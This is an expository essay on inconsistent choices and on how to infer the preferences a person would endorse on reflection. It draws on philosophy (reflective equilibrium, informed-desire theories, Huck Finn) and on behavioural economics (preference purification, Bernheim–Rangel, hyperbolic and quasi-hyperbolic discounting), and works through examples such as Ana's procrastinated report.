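# Inconsistent choices and multiple selves: inferring what a person would endorse on reflection

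## Inconsistent choices and why they hide what a person wants

Inconsistent choices are choices that no single stable ranking of the options could produce. They are common, and they make it harder to learn what a person wants by watching what the person does. For example, Ana decides on Sunday to write a report on Monday. On Monday she would rather write it on Tuesday, and on Tuesday she would rather write it on Wednesday. By Friday the report is late and she wishes she had kept to the plan. Even with a complete record of her plan, her delays and her regret, an observer would have trouble telling whether she wanted to write the report on Monday.

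Economists, philosophers and psychologists have worked on versions of that question. Many of them try to answer it by identifying the preference Ana would endorse on reflection, meaning the one she would approve after considering it with the relevant information and without haste. Nobody can observe that preference directly. An observer mostly has her choices to go on, and the usual rule for inferring preferences from choices fails when the choices conflict.

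### Reading preferences from choices

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a person's own evaluation of one thing relative to another, as when Ana prefers X to Y. Utility is a way of writing preferences as numbers. If u is Ana's utility function, then u(X) > u(Y) exactly when she prefers X to Y. Earlier economists used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure, but Vilfredo Pareto argued that they could not measure pleasure accurately. In the simplest modern form of utility, the numbers show only how she ranks the options, so any other numbers in the same order would represent her preferences equally well.

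Such numbers exist only if the preferences obey certain axioms, or rules of consistent choice. One is completeness, which means that Ana can compare any two options, even if she judges them equally good. Another is transitivity, which means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, so that economists could stop referring to mental states. This is the origin of revealed preference, the assumption that people want what they choose. Its test is called the weak axiom of revealed preference. If Ana takes X when Y is on offer, she must not take Y and leave X on any other menu that contains both. Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the test in 1950, as the philosopher Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. If a shopper passes the stronger version, some utility function would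 generate the same pattern of demand.

Economists also use the assumption to judge whether people are better or worse off. Bernheim sets out three premises for doing so: each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, our judgements come from coherent and stable preferences, and we seek to benefit ourselves when we choose. Suppose a policy leads Norma to eat a salad instead of a sandwich. If the premises hold, an economist can judge whether this is good for her from evidence about whether she would choose the salad over the sandwich. Without them, the question might seem a matter of opinion.

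Even consistent choices can mislead an observer who does not know what the chooser believes. In Beck's example, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste, believing it is avocado. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will predict Sam's later choices badly. In principle, an observer who learns what Sam believed can infer a preference for avocado instead. Ana's choices that week are harder to interpret, because she may have known every day exactly what the report involved and what would happen if she delayed it.

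### Over time, across descriptions and in cycles

Someone choosing between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days may think the extra $10 is worth another day's wait. Offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow, the same person may well take the $100. If they give both answers on the same afternoon, they haven't yet contradicted themselves, because a single ranking of the four dated payments could include both preferences. They contradict themselves a month later if they take the $100 they had planned to pass up for $110 the next day.

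The standard explanation is present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate burdens and rewards. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes it, people value a reward more as it gets closer, though economists use different formulas for the increase. When both rewards are far off, a person prefers the larger, later one. When the smaller one is close enough, its value overtakes the larger one's and the preference reverses. Someone who means to save for retirement can put it off for decades because on each payday they prefer one last indulgence. Ana's week follows the same pattern, with the effort of writing weighing more heavily on her when it is due today.

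Observers should not automatically attribute every change of mind to present bias, though. If it were the main cause, people who switch as the money comes closer should mostly switch to the earlier payment. *Four days later in Cincinnati* (Read, Frederick and Airoldi, 2012) followed people over time and found switches in both directions equally likely. *In Search of the Preference Reversal Zone*, a study whose methods a journal reviewed in advance, starts from the view that reversals are common in everyday life and in the laboratory, but that it is unclear whether anyone can predict when they will happen. So an observer who sees one reversal knows that the person's ranking changed but does not yet know why.

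Choices can also conflict when only the wording of the options changes. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, which comes to 200 lives on average. Most people chose the first. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that everyone would. Most of this group chose the second.

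Tversky and Kahneman held that rational choice rules out such reversals, and they also found them in real and hypothetical choices about money. An observer who saw only one wording of the disease problem would have confidently reached a quite different conclusion about how much risk people will accept when lives are at stake than an observer who saw only the other. But the two wordings went to different people, so the result does not show that any one person held both answers at once.

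The remaining kind of inconsistency doesn't depend on time or wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jay, who is considering three jobs. Job A is very stimulating and badly paid, job B is fairly stimulating and decently paid, and job C is dull and very well paid. Jay prefers A to B, and B to C, because in each case the difference in pay is too small to give up the more interesting work. But the difference in pay between A and C is large enough that he prefers C. Each comparison makes sense by itself, but together they form a cycle, so whichever job Jay takes, he prefers another. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible.

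The money pump is a well-known philosophical argument that such cycles are irrational. Suppose Alex has the same cycle of preferences over three computers, owns the type C machine and has $100. He will pay a dollar to swap C for B, another dollar to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. He now has the computer he started with and $97. The argument works only if Alex keeps paying for each swap however much he has already lost, and if the offers take him by surprise. Someone who sees what is happening can stop trading. The argument shows that acting on a cycle can lose a person money, but it doesn't show which of the three comparisons Alex ought to drop.

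### Three senses of deliberate irrationality

People sometimes break the rules of consistent choice knowingly, so we can't simply treat every choice that breaks an axiom as an error, delete it, and infer the person's preferences from the rest. The phrase "deliberate irrationality" covers at least three different things people might be doing when they break these rules.

A person may have noticed the conflict between their choices and decided to keep it, which makes the inconsistency an intentional violation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who is offered the last apple in the bowl and politely takes nothing. Had there been an orange as well, she would have taken the apple. This is formally inconsistent, because adding an orange she does not want should not make her want the apple. Yet Erna would not change her choices if someone pointed this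 out. Her choices become consistent if "the last apple" and "an apple with an orange left over" count as different options, but an observer then has to know which differences matter to Erna, and a list of what she ate does not show that.

A person may also knowingly act against their own judgement, which philosophers call weakness of will. On Wednesday Ana thinks that, all things considered, she ought to be writing, but she watches television. Richard Holton has proposed that weakness of will is instead a failure to stick to one's resolutions, whatever one's judgement at the time. Ana's Monday fits that account well. Sarah Stroud has argued that some procrastination fits neither account. Ana's would fit neither if she never settled on a particular day and correctly judged each morning that one more day's delay would do no harm.

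Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer shows where such a series can end. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 that passes an electric current through his body. Each week he may go up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each step looks like free money, and he never acts against his judgement about the next step. But high settings are agony, and once there he would gladly give back the fortune to return to zero.

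The last and strangest sense is making oneself irrational because it is to one's advantage. Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that being visibly and reliably rational is not always an advantage in a conflict. A threat that would hurt the person making it is hard to believe if that person is known for good sense, and a negotiator who seems capable of anything may get a better deal. Derek Parfit, who discussed such cases as "rational irrationality", gave an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells with a man called Moe. A robber breaks into Moe's house and threatens to shoot his children unless he opens the safe. Moe thinks the robber will probably kill them all anyway, to leave no witnesses, so he takes a drug that causes brief irrationality. Soon he is reeling about the room and telling the robber to go ahead. Threats no longer affect him and the police are on their way,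 so the robber's best move is to leave.

An observer who treats the choices of Erna, Ana and Moe as the same kind of error would try to correct them in ways that don't help. Pressing the last apple on Erna would embarrass her. Giving Moe an antidote would restore the robber's leverage, and taking Moe at his word would be worse, since the observer would conclude that he does not mind losing his children. Ana does make a mistake, but it is in what she does on Wednesday. She already judges correctly that she ought to be writing, so explaining why she shouldn't delay would tell her nothing new.

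A record of choices is not enough to tell these cases apart. Bernheim points out that economists often try to do so with circular reasoning. They identify mistakes by looking for choices that conflict with a person's true preferences, but they infer those preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. One way out is to define a mistake as a choice the person would withdraw once they clearly saw that it conflicted with their other choices or principles. On Friday, Ana would withdraw most of the choices she made that week, while Erna would withdraw none of hers.

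### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers already had a method for settling conflicts of this sort. In 1955 Nelson Goodman argued that an inference is justified if it follows valid rules, and that the rules are justified if they agree with the particular inferences we accept, as Encyclopedia.com's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains. John Rawls applied the idea to moral philosophy in 1971 and named it reflective equilibrium. In his version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person starts from considered judgements, which are those they make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. The person then looks for general principles that fit those judgements, and revises one or the other where they disagree. In a narrow equilibrium, the principles do little more than tidy up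 the starting judgements. In a wide one, the person also weighs rival principles and the arguments for them, and may have to give up any of the judgements. According to an earlier version of the Stanford entry, the process ends when the person no longer feels inclined to revise anything. Nothing guarantees that anyone will reach that point, or that two ways of revising would produce the same result.

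Rawls had moral judgements in mind, and the method fits personal preferences less well, since Ana cannot be a disinterested judge of when to write her own report. But she can still compare "tonight I would rather rest" with "I do not want to keep missing deadlines" and decide which to revise. She might give up the wish to rest, or she might decide that the deadline was pointless.

### Reconsidering the choices or dividing the person

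One way to infer what a person would endorse is to show them their conflicting choices, let them reconsider, and treat whatever they withdraw as a mistake and whatever they keep as evidence of what they want. This aims at something close to what philosophers call ideally considered preferences, the ones a person would have after thorough deliberation, in a calm mood, with full information and no errors of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there seems to be no easy way to work these out from a person's current preferences. There may not be a single set to find. Some gaps in a person's preferences can be filled in only one way, as when Jay has not thought about a fourth job. Others could be filled in several ways, and then the person would be forming a new preference by reflecting, not discovering one they already had.

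The other approach doesn't try to resolve the conflict, and instead treats the person as several selves. Each self is a part or time-slice of the person with its own preferences, and the person behaves inconsistently because the selves take turns or compete. The economist Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice Theory*, opens a lecture with Jerry Seinfeld's joke about Night Guy, who stays up as late as he likes because getting up after five hours of sleep is Morning Guy's problem. Sunday's Ana and Monday's Ana are related in much the same way. The comparison between a divided mind and a divided state goes back to Plato, and it raises a problem familiar from politics, since rules that seem fair can combine several consistent rankings into an inconsistent one.

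Bernheim thinks people add up the many sides of their experience only when they have to choose or answer a question, and the result can change as circumstances make one side or another stand out. He doubts both that a person has one set of true preferences and that a person is made up of several selves, an idea he likens to a mild form of multiple personality disorder. If he is right, Ana had no settled preference about Monday until someone asked her or Monday arrived.

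Under either approach, the record of choices alone doesn't settle which judgment should count. If there are several selves, someone has to decide whose preferences count when they disagree. If Ana is to reconsider, she has to do it at some particular time. On Sunday the effort is still a day away, on Monday she can feel it, and on Friday she is looking back at an effort she never made. Her verdict may well differ each day, and it is not obvious which one should count.

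## Philosophical arguments for and against relying on reflection

Ana gives different verdicts on her report on Sunday, Monday and Friday. An observer could avoid choosing between the days by working out what she would want if she knew everything relevant, could picture it vividly and were thinking clearly. Many philosophers believe that whatever she would want under those conditions is good for her because she would want it.

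Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends this view and credits John Stuart Mill with helping to inspire it. Mill compared two things by asking which one someone fully acquainted with both would prefer. People's actual desires often differ from such informed preferences. In one of Sobel's examples, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would make her unhappy. In another, a person has no wish to eat pineapple but would love it after one bite. In both cases, what would benefit the person differs from what they currently want.

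### What the theories idealise

Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what an improved version of that person would want the actual one to want. The improved version has full and vivid knowledge of the person's character and circumstances, and makes no errors in reasoning from ends to means. It matters that the improved version gives advice, because what she would choose for herself may not suit the actual person. A version of Ana who never put anything off would not need a friend to phone every evening and ask how many pages she had written. But knowing that the actual Ana does put things off, she might well want her to have such a friend.

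David Lewis's 1989 account of value relies mainly on imagination. He argued that something is a value if we would be disposed to desire to desire it once we had imagined it as fully as we could. Ana knows on Monday that a late report will cause trouble, but she hasn't pictured herself sitting opposite her manager on Friday with nothing to hand over.

Michael Smith's 1994 theory is about what people have reason to do, which need not be what is best for them. It holds that they have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. For Smith, that means having all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and having deliberated until their desires form a coherent whole. He also discussed a squash player who has just lost badly and wants to hit his opponent with the racket. If the player were calm, he would walk over and shake hands. But his calm self would advise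 his furious self to keep his distance, because he might lash out at close range.

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account looks at how a person's actual desires relate to one another, not at what an improved version of the person would want. People want to have or lack certain desires, as when someone wants not to want to smoke. Frankfurt called these second-order desires. He was mainly interested in cases where a person wants to act on a particular desire. His unwilling addict craves a drug but also wants to abstain, and wants the desire to abstain to be the one he acts on. When he acts on the craving instead, he takes the drug against his own will. A willing addict has the same craving and is glad to have it.

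Frankfurt meant to explain free will and what makes someone a person, but his distinction also gives an observer a way to decide which of a person's inconsistent choices to favour. On Wednesday Ana wants to watch television but wishes she wanted to write, so the observer would favour writing. But a second-order desire is also a desire, and Gary Watson asked in 1975 why it should have any special authority. Smith, as Sobel notes, argued that a theory built on desires gives no reason to favour it over a stronger desire. Frankfurt answered that the questioning ends once a person commits decisively to one of the desires. That may explain why Ana stops deliberating, but it does less to explain why anyone should trust the result, especially if she got her second-order desires from people who taught her to be ashamed of harmless pleasures.

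### No one can try every life

If full information includes knowing what every possible life would be like, a fully informed person has to know all of that at once. In the 1990s Connie Rosati, Sobel and others argued that nobody could. In Sobel's example of a first kiss, Ana could have had many different first kisses, but after one of them she can no longer experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone. She could perhaps forget each one before the next, but to compare them she would have to remember them all at the end, when she would be a person with a great deal of experience.

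Rosati also argued that how a life feels depends on the temperament of the person living it. A solitary woman would have to become sociable to learn what a sociable life is like for a sociable person, and she would then judge her old quiet evenings as a sociable person does. Neither temperament is obviously the right one to judge from.

One reply is to require less. Lewis required accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every truth, and Bernard Williams, who held a similar theory about reasons, required only that the person have no false beliefs. That seems to be enough for everyday choices. Ana has spent many evenings writing and many watching television, so she can compare the two without sampling every life she might have led. The objection has more force for choices that would change her character, such as whether to have children. In 2009 Sobel, who helped raise the objection,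 still considered informed-desire theories the most plausible account of well-being, but he did not claim to have answered it.

### Why an improved verdict should have authority

In 2005 David Enoch raised a problem that would remain even if these theories gave the right answer in every case. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to put a fresh battery in their watch, because the watch can be wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and the battery would make no difference. Similarly, improving Ana's information makes sense if there is already a fact about what is good for her and better-informed desires would help to detect it. But on these theories there is no such independent fact, because her desires make things good for her.

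Enoch concluded that the theories face a dilemma. People who think desires make things good have a natural reason to start with people's actual desires, but these give the wrong answer about the doomed marriage. Switching to improved desires gives a better answer, but that seems to be the only reason for switching.

Sobel replied with his own analogy. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a tester clears the person's palate between flavours and varies the order. The tester needs no view about which flavour is best, and only wants to keep other tastes, such as toothpaste, from affecting the person's response to the ice cream. Sobel thinks information does the same for desires. The woman wants the marriage she imagines, which nobody can offer her. Her desire would be for the real marriage only if it survived an accurate understanding of what that marriage would be like. He also points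 out that a philosopher who wanted to rig a theory would be unlikely to choose one whose answers are so hard to work out.

Enoch maintained his position in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel's reply seems to justify correcting a person's information and imagination, but it is less clear that it justifies requiring calm or coherence. The squash player may know exactly what hitting his opponent would be like and still want to do it. Ana knows on Monday what an evening of writing involves. Henry Sidgwick, whom Sobel quotes, wanted the forecast behind a desire to be emotional as well as intellectual, so Ana's forecast would have to include how bad she will feel on Friday. But then her judgement on Friday would have to include an equally vivid sense of how tired she was on Monday. Even with a perfect understanding of both feelings, she would still have to weigh them.

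### Where reflection ends up

Reflection may also reach different conclusions depending on where it starts and the order in which experiences come. Suppose Ana wants to decide how much her career should matter to her, and plans to spend a month volunteering in a hospice and a month working at a friend's startup. If she goes to the hospice first, she may see her friend's sixteen-hour days as a waste of a life. If she goes to the startup first, she may arrive at the hospice already determined to build something before she dies. In both cases she ends up with the same information, but her values differ depending on the order.

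More facts won't necessarily make the two results match, because people can agree on all the facts and still want different things for their own sake. So a theorist has to say which way of reflecting is right. Ana's present opinions about how to reflect might settle it, but those may conflict too, and she may be wrong about them. Relying on her opinions after reflection would be circular. She would also approve of almost any process afterward, since if a cult converted her, she would probably be grateful for the conversion.

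A hopeful reply is that the routes converge if people follow them far enough. Smith expected the desires of fully rational people to converge, but nobody can reflect for long enough to check. A more modest reply is to accept that there may be several endpoints and rely on what they have in common. Whichever month comes first, Ana is unlikely to decide that she should spend her evenings on programmes she doesn't enjoy while a deadline goes by. Reflection could then rule out some of her choices without ranking all the others. Where the endpoints differ, her conclusion is partly a decision about what sort of person to be, and an observer could not have inferred it from her earlier choices.

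### Huckleberry Finn

Impulse may sometimes be better than reflection, a possibility the arguments so far have left out. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck Finn, a boy from the slaveholding South, travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is robbing the owner. As Jim nears freedom, Huck's conscience torments him, and he resolves to turn Jim in. He sets off in a canoe to do it and meets two armed men hunting for runaways, who ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, and says "white". Afterwards he blames himself for being weak.

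Jonathan Bennett, writing in 1974, saw this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Huck never works out that his principles are wrong, and all the arguments he can think of favour betraying Jim, but his feelings stop him. Bennett compared Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who acknowledged that mass murder strained human feeling and urged his men to overcome that strain as a duty. Bennett thought people should use their sympathies to check their principles, though he did not think they should always follow their sympathies.

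Nomy Arpaly goes further and argues that Huck acts on more than a lucky impulse. On the raft he has come to see Jim as a person like himself, and this moves him even though he couldn't offer it as a reason. She argues that someone can act more rationally by going against their considered judgement than by following it. Another of her examples concerns a person's own good, rather than what they owe to someone else, as in Huck's case. Emily believes that she ought to finish a doctorate in chemistry, but she grows restless and sad. The work does not suit her talents, and she is not much like the people who thrive in the programme. Her unhappiness is a response to these facts, although she has never put them together into an argument. If she quits on what feels like a whim, she may be acting on better reasons than the ones she would give for staying.

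Railton and Lewis can reply that Huck reflects with false beliefs and with no principles except those of his town, so his verdict isn't the one their theories rely on. A Huck who knew more, and could imagine slavery as Jim had lived it, would presumably approve of the lie. This reply protects the theories, but it doesn't help an observer much, because the observer only meets the actual Huck. Frankfurt can't reply as easily, because Huck wants his conscience to win that night. An observer who corrected Huck's choice to match his stated judgement would hand Jim over. Emily's observer would do better to ask what was making her miserable before treating her decision to quit as a lapse.

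### Purifying preferences in economics

Economists have had a similar argument over preference purification, which treats a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructs what the person would have chosen by reasoning correctly. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges" that steer people by changing how options appear, described bad decisions as ones people would not make if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that purification treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychologists can explain how the shell distorts choices, but nobody has explained how the agent inside arrives at consistent preferences.

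One example comes from an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had received a mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at a median of $3.12. The gap is hard to justify, but that doesn't show whether the first price is too high or the second too low.

Infante and colleagues argue that even perfect reasoning might not help. They imagine a cafeteria customer called Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give and what the fruit would do for his health. If those facts don't settle whether pleasure or health matters more, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whatever is in front, as Joe does. He might decide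 that he ought to have a fixed ranking and pick one arbitrarily, but an observer would learn nothing about Joe from that choice.

They find the same problem in a famous piece of actual reflection. Leonard Savage, who developed the axioms of expected utility theory, considered a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais:

| Choice | Option | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
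|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Gamble 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| First | Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Second | Gamble 3 | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| Second | Gamble 4 | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Savage, like many people, initially preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3. In expected utility theory, the value of a gamble is the utility of each prize multiplied by its probability, added up. Let u(0), u(5) and u(25) be the utilities of winning nothing, $500,000 and $2,500,000. Preferring gamble 1 means that

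u(5) > 0.10u(25) + 0.89u(5) + 0.01u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(5) from both sides leaves

0.11u(5) > 0.10u(25) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3 gives the same expression with the inequality reversed, so no set of utilities allows both preferences.

Savage then pictured the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets. In each choice, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble he took, so he ignored them. The other 11 left a choice between a certain $500,000 and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the certain prize, so he switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3 and felt he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues accept that he was entitled to do this. They argue that he had introduced a third choice and used his feelings about it to overrule one of the other two. Another person might trust a different feeling, and Savage's reflection does not show what an ordinary person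 with the original pair of preferences really wants.

They accept making inconsistent data consistent for practical purposes, but object to claiming that the person held the resulting ranking all along. For example, a doctor treating an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent survey answers to go on, and may have to force them into a consistent ranking to make a decision.

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questioned these criticisms, including the claim that purified preferences have no psychological basis. In their rejoinder, *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe his main example as a version of Joe who generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges. Hausman thinks an observer can infer that this Joe prefers fruit without supposing a rational agent inside him. The observer needs only an account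 of what matters most to Joe, which Joe can confirm or dispute.

Infante and colleagues respond by adding detail to the story. Their Joe cares about his health, but he also values small pleasures and a little spontaneity. When he looks at his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cake. If he had gone to the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he would have regretted having to eat fruit. Asking him which Joe is the true one doesn't help, because his answer may depend on where he is when asked. Hausman's inference looks sound if a person's regrets all point the same way, but much weaker if he would regret either choice. A single expression of regret is not enough for an observer to tell which kind of person Joe is.

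In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2021) accepts much of this criticism and presents part of it as a dilemma. If purified preferences are actual states of mind, everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgement, which is implausible for people who make Allais's pair of choices. If the preferences are hypothetical, they may have little to do with what the person cares about now. For example, a person who knew everything might have no wish to read or learn, but that does not justify taking away their books while they still want to read.

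Her solution is to start from people's desires about the features of their options, such as taste, price and healthiness. Like Bernheim, she thinks that people form a preference only when they have to choose, and she adds that they can do it badly. She defends a method that Bernheim developed with Antonio Rangel. An economist first discards choices that clearly depend on a misunderstanding, such as when a vegetarian with a sweet tooth avoids mince pies because he thinks they contain meat. Among the remaining choices, x counts as better than y for a person only if they never choose y when x is available, however the options are presented. If they sometimes choose x and sometimes y, the economist leaves open which is better for them.

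This avoids the inner agent, because it doesn't require anyone to have a complete ranking, but it often gives no answer. It would not settle whether cake or fruit is better for Joe or, unless Ana had misunderstood something, whether Monday was the right day for her to write. Thoma also admits that it allows some paternalism, since it lets an economist overrule people about how to get what they want. In a later exchange about how to interpret preferences, Thoma (2023), *Reply to Hausman*, notes that Hausman, answering her and other critics, concedes that the constraints of decision theory are idealisations.

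Oliver (2024), in *On choice inconsistency*, thinks that observers often make what he calls the "error error", which is to assume that when two choices conflict, one of them must be wrong. A customer might choose cake at the front of the counter because it seems fresher there, or because its position makes them think about how it would go with the rest of the meal, and the observer can't see these reasons. Oliver doesn't trust what people say on reflection either. Smokers who say they want to quit may be saying what they think an interviewer wants to hear, or may be underrating how much they enjoy smoking. Like Thoma, he would still correct plain misunderstandings, as when a British shop orders shoes from abroad without realising the sizes are American.

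One of Oliver's arguments seems too strong. People offered two bets often choose the one that is likely to pay a modest sum, yet put a higher price on the one that offers a small chance of a large sum. Oliver reasons that if people were merely confused, their inconsistencies would go in both directions equally often. Because they mostly go one way, he infers that they are intentional. But errors can be systematic too, as when a bathroom scale always reads two kilos too heavy. Oliver also suggests that people fix on the size of the payoff when they set a price, which sounds more like a bias than an intention. His better evidence comes from experiments in which most people kept their answers after someone explained the conflict to them.

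### Choices the person confirms

Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference?*, proposes letting people decide which of their own choices count. In his example, Norah chooses an apple over a Snickers bar to eat in a week, but takes the Snickers when the week is up. He based the example on an experiment in which between 62% and 82% of people who had chosen a healthy snack in advance switched to an unhealthy one when the time came. Bernheim and Rangel's basic standard doesn't determine which snack is better for Norah. An economist who trusts only choices made after cool deliberation would probably say that the apple is, whereas Ferreira would ask Norah which of her two choices should count.

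Ferreira counts a past choice as confirmed if, when the person evaluates it, she would want herself to make it again with the same options and in the same conditions. What she would want herself to choose may differ from what she expects to choose. Ferreira regards the answers as an observable measure of something like Frankfurt's second-order desires. If Norah would want herself to take the Snickers in both situations, then the Snickers is better for her by her own standards when she evaluates the choice, even though she chose it on impulse.

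Ferreira argues that this standard handles cases that the others get wrong. Norah might think carefully, buy standard travel insurance, and later wish she had bought the premium kind. Her choice was deliberate and she never contradicted it, but she no longer stands by it. Or she might give up pork chops for a vegetarian roast because she has come to care about animals. Her new orders conflict with her old ones, but only because she has changed her mind. Ferreira also argues that respecting people as the authorities on their own lives means respecting the choices they want others to respect, which may not be all of their choices.

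The method does not always produce a ranking. If Norah smokes whenever she can but would want herself not to, her record contains no choice she confirms. Ferreira would then have the observer stay neutral about whether smoking is better for her. A government could still leave smoking legal and offer free help to people who want to quit. If someone confirms both of two conflicting choices, as Erna might with the last apple, the conflict stays in the record as an intentional violation.

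Confirmation has an advantage over purification, because the observer does not have to invent a rational Norah and guess what she would say. But the actual Norah can be wrong in the way Huck was, and Ferreira acknowledges that people may answer dishonestly or be swayed by the wording of the question. A later Norah may also disagree with her answer. In another part of the snack experiment, which Infante and colleagues describe, workers choosing a snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than if they chose just after lunch. An observer who asked Norah to confirm her choice at both times might well get two different answers.

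## Formal models that split a person into several selves

If Norah's answer depends on the time of day, she can be described as several selves. Economists have built mathematical models on that idea since the 1950s. Each model has a part that stays the same, which its designers usually regard as what the person wants, and a part that pulls choices away from it. Given that split, the mathematics shows when someone will put things off, give up or pay to have fewer options. It doesn't show whether the split is in the right place, and different models put it in different places.

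### Why plans come apart

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who makes the best possible plan today will still want to follow it later if nothing unexpected happens. He distinguished two reasons for giving weight to a future pleasure. A man might look forward to drinking champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, which is as good a reason in March as in August. But he might also care about it more just because the date is getting closer, and that can lead him to change his plans.

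Strotz proved that people who discount rewards by how far away they are will keep to their plans only if they discount at a constant rate, meaning that each extra day of waiting multiplies a reward's value by the same factor. If the factor is 0.95, $110 tomorrow is worth $104.50 today, so the person would rather wait for it than take $100 now. Adding 30 days to both delays shrinks both values in the same proportion, so the preference doesn't change.

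The psychologist George Ainslie, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites on preference reversals, described people and other animals with a different curve. On this curve, a hyperbola, a reward that is d days away is worth its full value multiplied by 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means more impatience. If k is 0.2, a day's wait starting now takes off a sixth of a reward's value, but a 31st day takes off less than 3%. That is enough to reverse a preference:

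| When the $100 would arrive | Present value of the $100 | Present value of $110 a day later |
|---|---|---|
| In 30 days | $14.29 | $15.28 |
| In 5 days | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| Today | $100.00 | $91.67 |

Strotz called the curve that overweights the present a person's "true" discount function, and thought that parents and social pressure teach many people to plan as if they had a steadier one. In practice he still trusted long-range plans more. A man deciding in 1955 how to divide his money between 1960 and 1970 has no immediate pleasure at stake, so Strotz would have let him bind himself to the decision. But this was a practical suggestion. He wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and his equations include no ranking of them.

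A person who isn't divided into several selves can also have a declining discount rate. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, describe someone who is perfectly patient but unsure whether a promised reward will ever arrive. The longer the payer goes without defaulting, the more reliable the payer looks, so each further week of waiting seems less risky than the one before. This person's discount rate falls with delay, but they have no self-control problem and no reason to restrict their own options. Someone else's rate might fall because they perceive long delays as shorter than they are. They would want to correct the misperception, as with an optical illusion, rather than restrict their options.

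### Ana's report in numbers

The model that behavioural economists use most often replaces the hyperbola with a single drop between now and later. It is called quasi-hyperbolic discounting:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

u₀ is how good or bad today is for the person, u₁ is the same for tomorrow, and so on. The factor δ represents ordinary, steady patience. The factor β, which is less than 1 for someone with present bias, reduces the weight of everything after today by the same proportion. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised the formula in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs its own welfare against that of its descendants. David Laibson later applied it to a single person, treating that person's successive selves like generations.

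Suppose that writing the report costs Ana 6 units of effort on the day she does it and brings a benefit of 10 at some later date. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1, so that she has no other discounting. On Monday her options look like this:

- Writing today is worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1.
- Writing tomorrow is worth 0.5 × (−6 + 10) = 2.
- Never writing is worth 0.

She decides to write tomorrow. On Tuesday the numbers are the same, so she decides to write on Wednesday. If she is naive, meaning that she doesn't foresee her own present bias, she can keep postponing forever, each time sincerely intending to write the next day.

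A sophisticated Ana would also like tomorrow's Ana to write the report, but she foresees that tomorrow's Ana will value writing it at −1 and refuse. The plan worth 2 is therefore unavailable. She can only choose between writing today, worth −1, and not writing, worth 0, so she doesn't write it either. An observer who saw only whether the report got written could not tell the two Anas apart.

The sophisticated Ana would gladly give a friend something beforehand that she forfeits if the report isn't done tomorrow. For this to work, the loss would have to exceed 1 unit if she felt it immediately, or 2 if she felt it later, because she halves later losses too. The naive Ana would see no point in the arrangement, since she is sure she will write the report anyway.

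Whether a deadline helps depends on what happens when it passes. If Friday is the last chance to write the report, both Anas compare −1 with 0 on Friday and don't write it. If they have no way out of writing it by Friday, both write it on Friday. A last-chance deadline works only for tasks that take less effort. With an effort of 4, writing on the last day would be worth −4 + 5 = 1, which is more than the 0 from not writing. In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) call a task "β-worthwhile" if the person would rather do it now than never.

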